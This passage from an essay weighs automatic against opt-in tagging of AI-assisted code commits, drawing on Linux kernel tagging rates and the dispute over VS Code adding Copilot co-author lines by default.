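People forget to tag AI help, and the Linux figures are the best evidence for this. The kernel had a written rule, senior maintainers who wanted the tag, and contributors used to adding trailers, yet only about one commit in ten had the tag. An optional setting in a code editor, which most users will never open, would surely do worse.

At that level of compliance, a reviewer can infer very little from a missing tag. Suppose, for illustration, that AI helped with 50 of every 100 commits and that contributors tagged 10 of those 50. Of the 90 untagged commits, 40 (44%) would have had AI help, so a missing tag would lower the reviewer's estimate only from 50% to 44%. If a tool tagged 45 of the 50 automatically and added no false tags, only 5 of the 55 untagged commits (about 9%) would have had AI help.

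Reviewers such as Kroah-Hartman and Pinchart have said they would use the information. Employers also have reasons to want it. A company that finds a flaw in AI-generated code will want to look for similar code elsewhere, and its staff may not remember which parts were AI-generated.

Voluntary disclosure is also unfair to the people who comply. If mostly core contributors tag their patches, as Brauner observed, any extra scrutiny falls on them, while a less careful contributor who discloses nothing gets an ordinary review. Labeling everyone's work by default reduces this unfairness.

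### The case for asking first

Whoever submits a commit under their own name has to answer for what it contains. The Linux rules don't allow an AI agent to sign off on a commit because only a human can make the legal certification. A statement about who wrote the code is less formal, but it can matter to an employer or in a copyright dispute. A person who may have to defend that statement should at least have read it.

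The committer also knows things that no editor can detect. They may have rewritten a suggestion completely, or taken the whole design from a chatbot in a browser. They may be contributing to a project that wants AI help disclosed in the pull request and bans the co-author trailer. Choosing the right record requires knowing the project's rules and how the code was written.

Asking catches errors as well, and would have exposed VS Code's faulty detection sooner.

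The two arguments conflict less than the dispute over VS Code suggested. Microsoft let users choose between a hidden co-author line and no line. An editor could instead look for AI edits by default, because people need help remembering them, and show the line in the message box, because people also need to approve it and be able to reword or delete it.

Busy people would stop reading a visible proposal and accept whatever it contained, and anyone who wanted to hide AI help could delete it. Letting them delete it would lose little, because they could already avoid VS Code's line by committing from the command line. For a person's own commits, a visible proposal that is on by default seems better than either of Microsoft's defaults. Agents that make their own commits can reasonably sign them without asking each time.

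### Which complaints accurate detection would have met

If VS Code had detected AI-generated code perfectly in April 2026 and changed nothing else, it would have resolved the most serious complaint, that Copilot was credited for completions it hadn't supplied. People who kept the AI features off would also have had no co-author lines, even though the Git extension ignored `chat.disableAIFeatures`, because there would have been nothing to detect. The only exception would have been someone who accepted a suggestion and then turned the features off before committing.

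Employees who obeyed a ban on Copilot would not have risked a false accusation. Researchers would still have seen a jump in Copilot credits in late April, but all of the credits would have been accurate.

Accepting the comma from Copilot would still have made Copilot a co-author, which was correct under the `all` setting's definition of co-authorship. Requiring a minimum amount of help, or using a word like "assisted", would address dhimmel's objection to that definition.

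Accurate credits would not have satisfied people who objected to how Microsoft made the change, because it would still have changed the default without notice and added a line they couldn't see until after the commit. People who saw the line as an advertisement would have had the same complaint as Brauner, who objected to tags that were presumably accurate. Replacing "Copilot" with "LLM" would have addressed that complaint, but developers would no longer have known which product to check if one turned out to be faulty.

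Some projects would have been no better off. Kubernetes, for one, bans AI co-author lines even when they are true.
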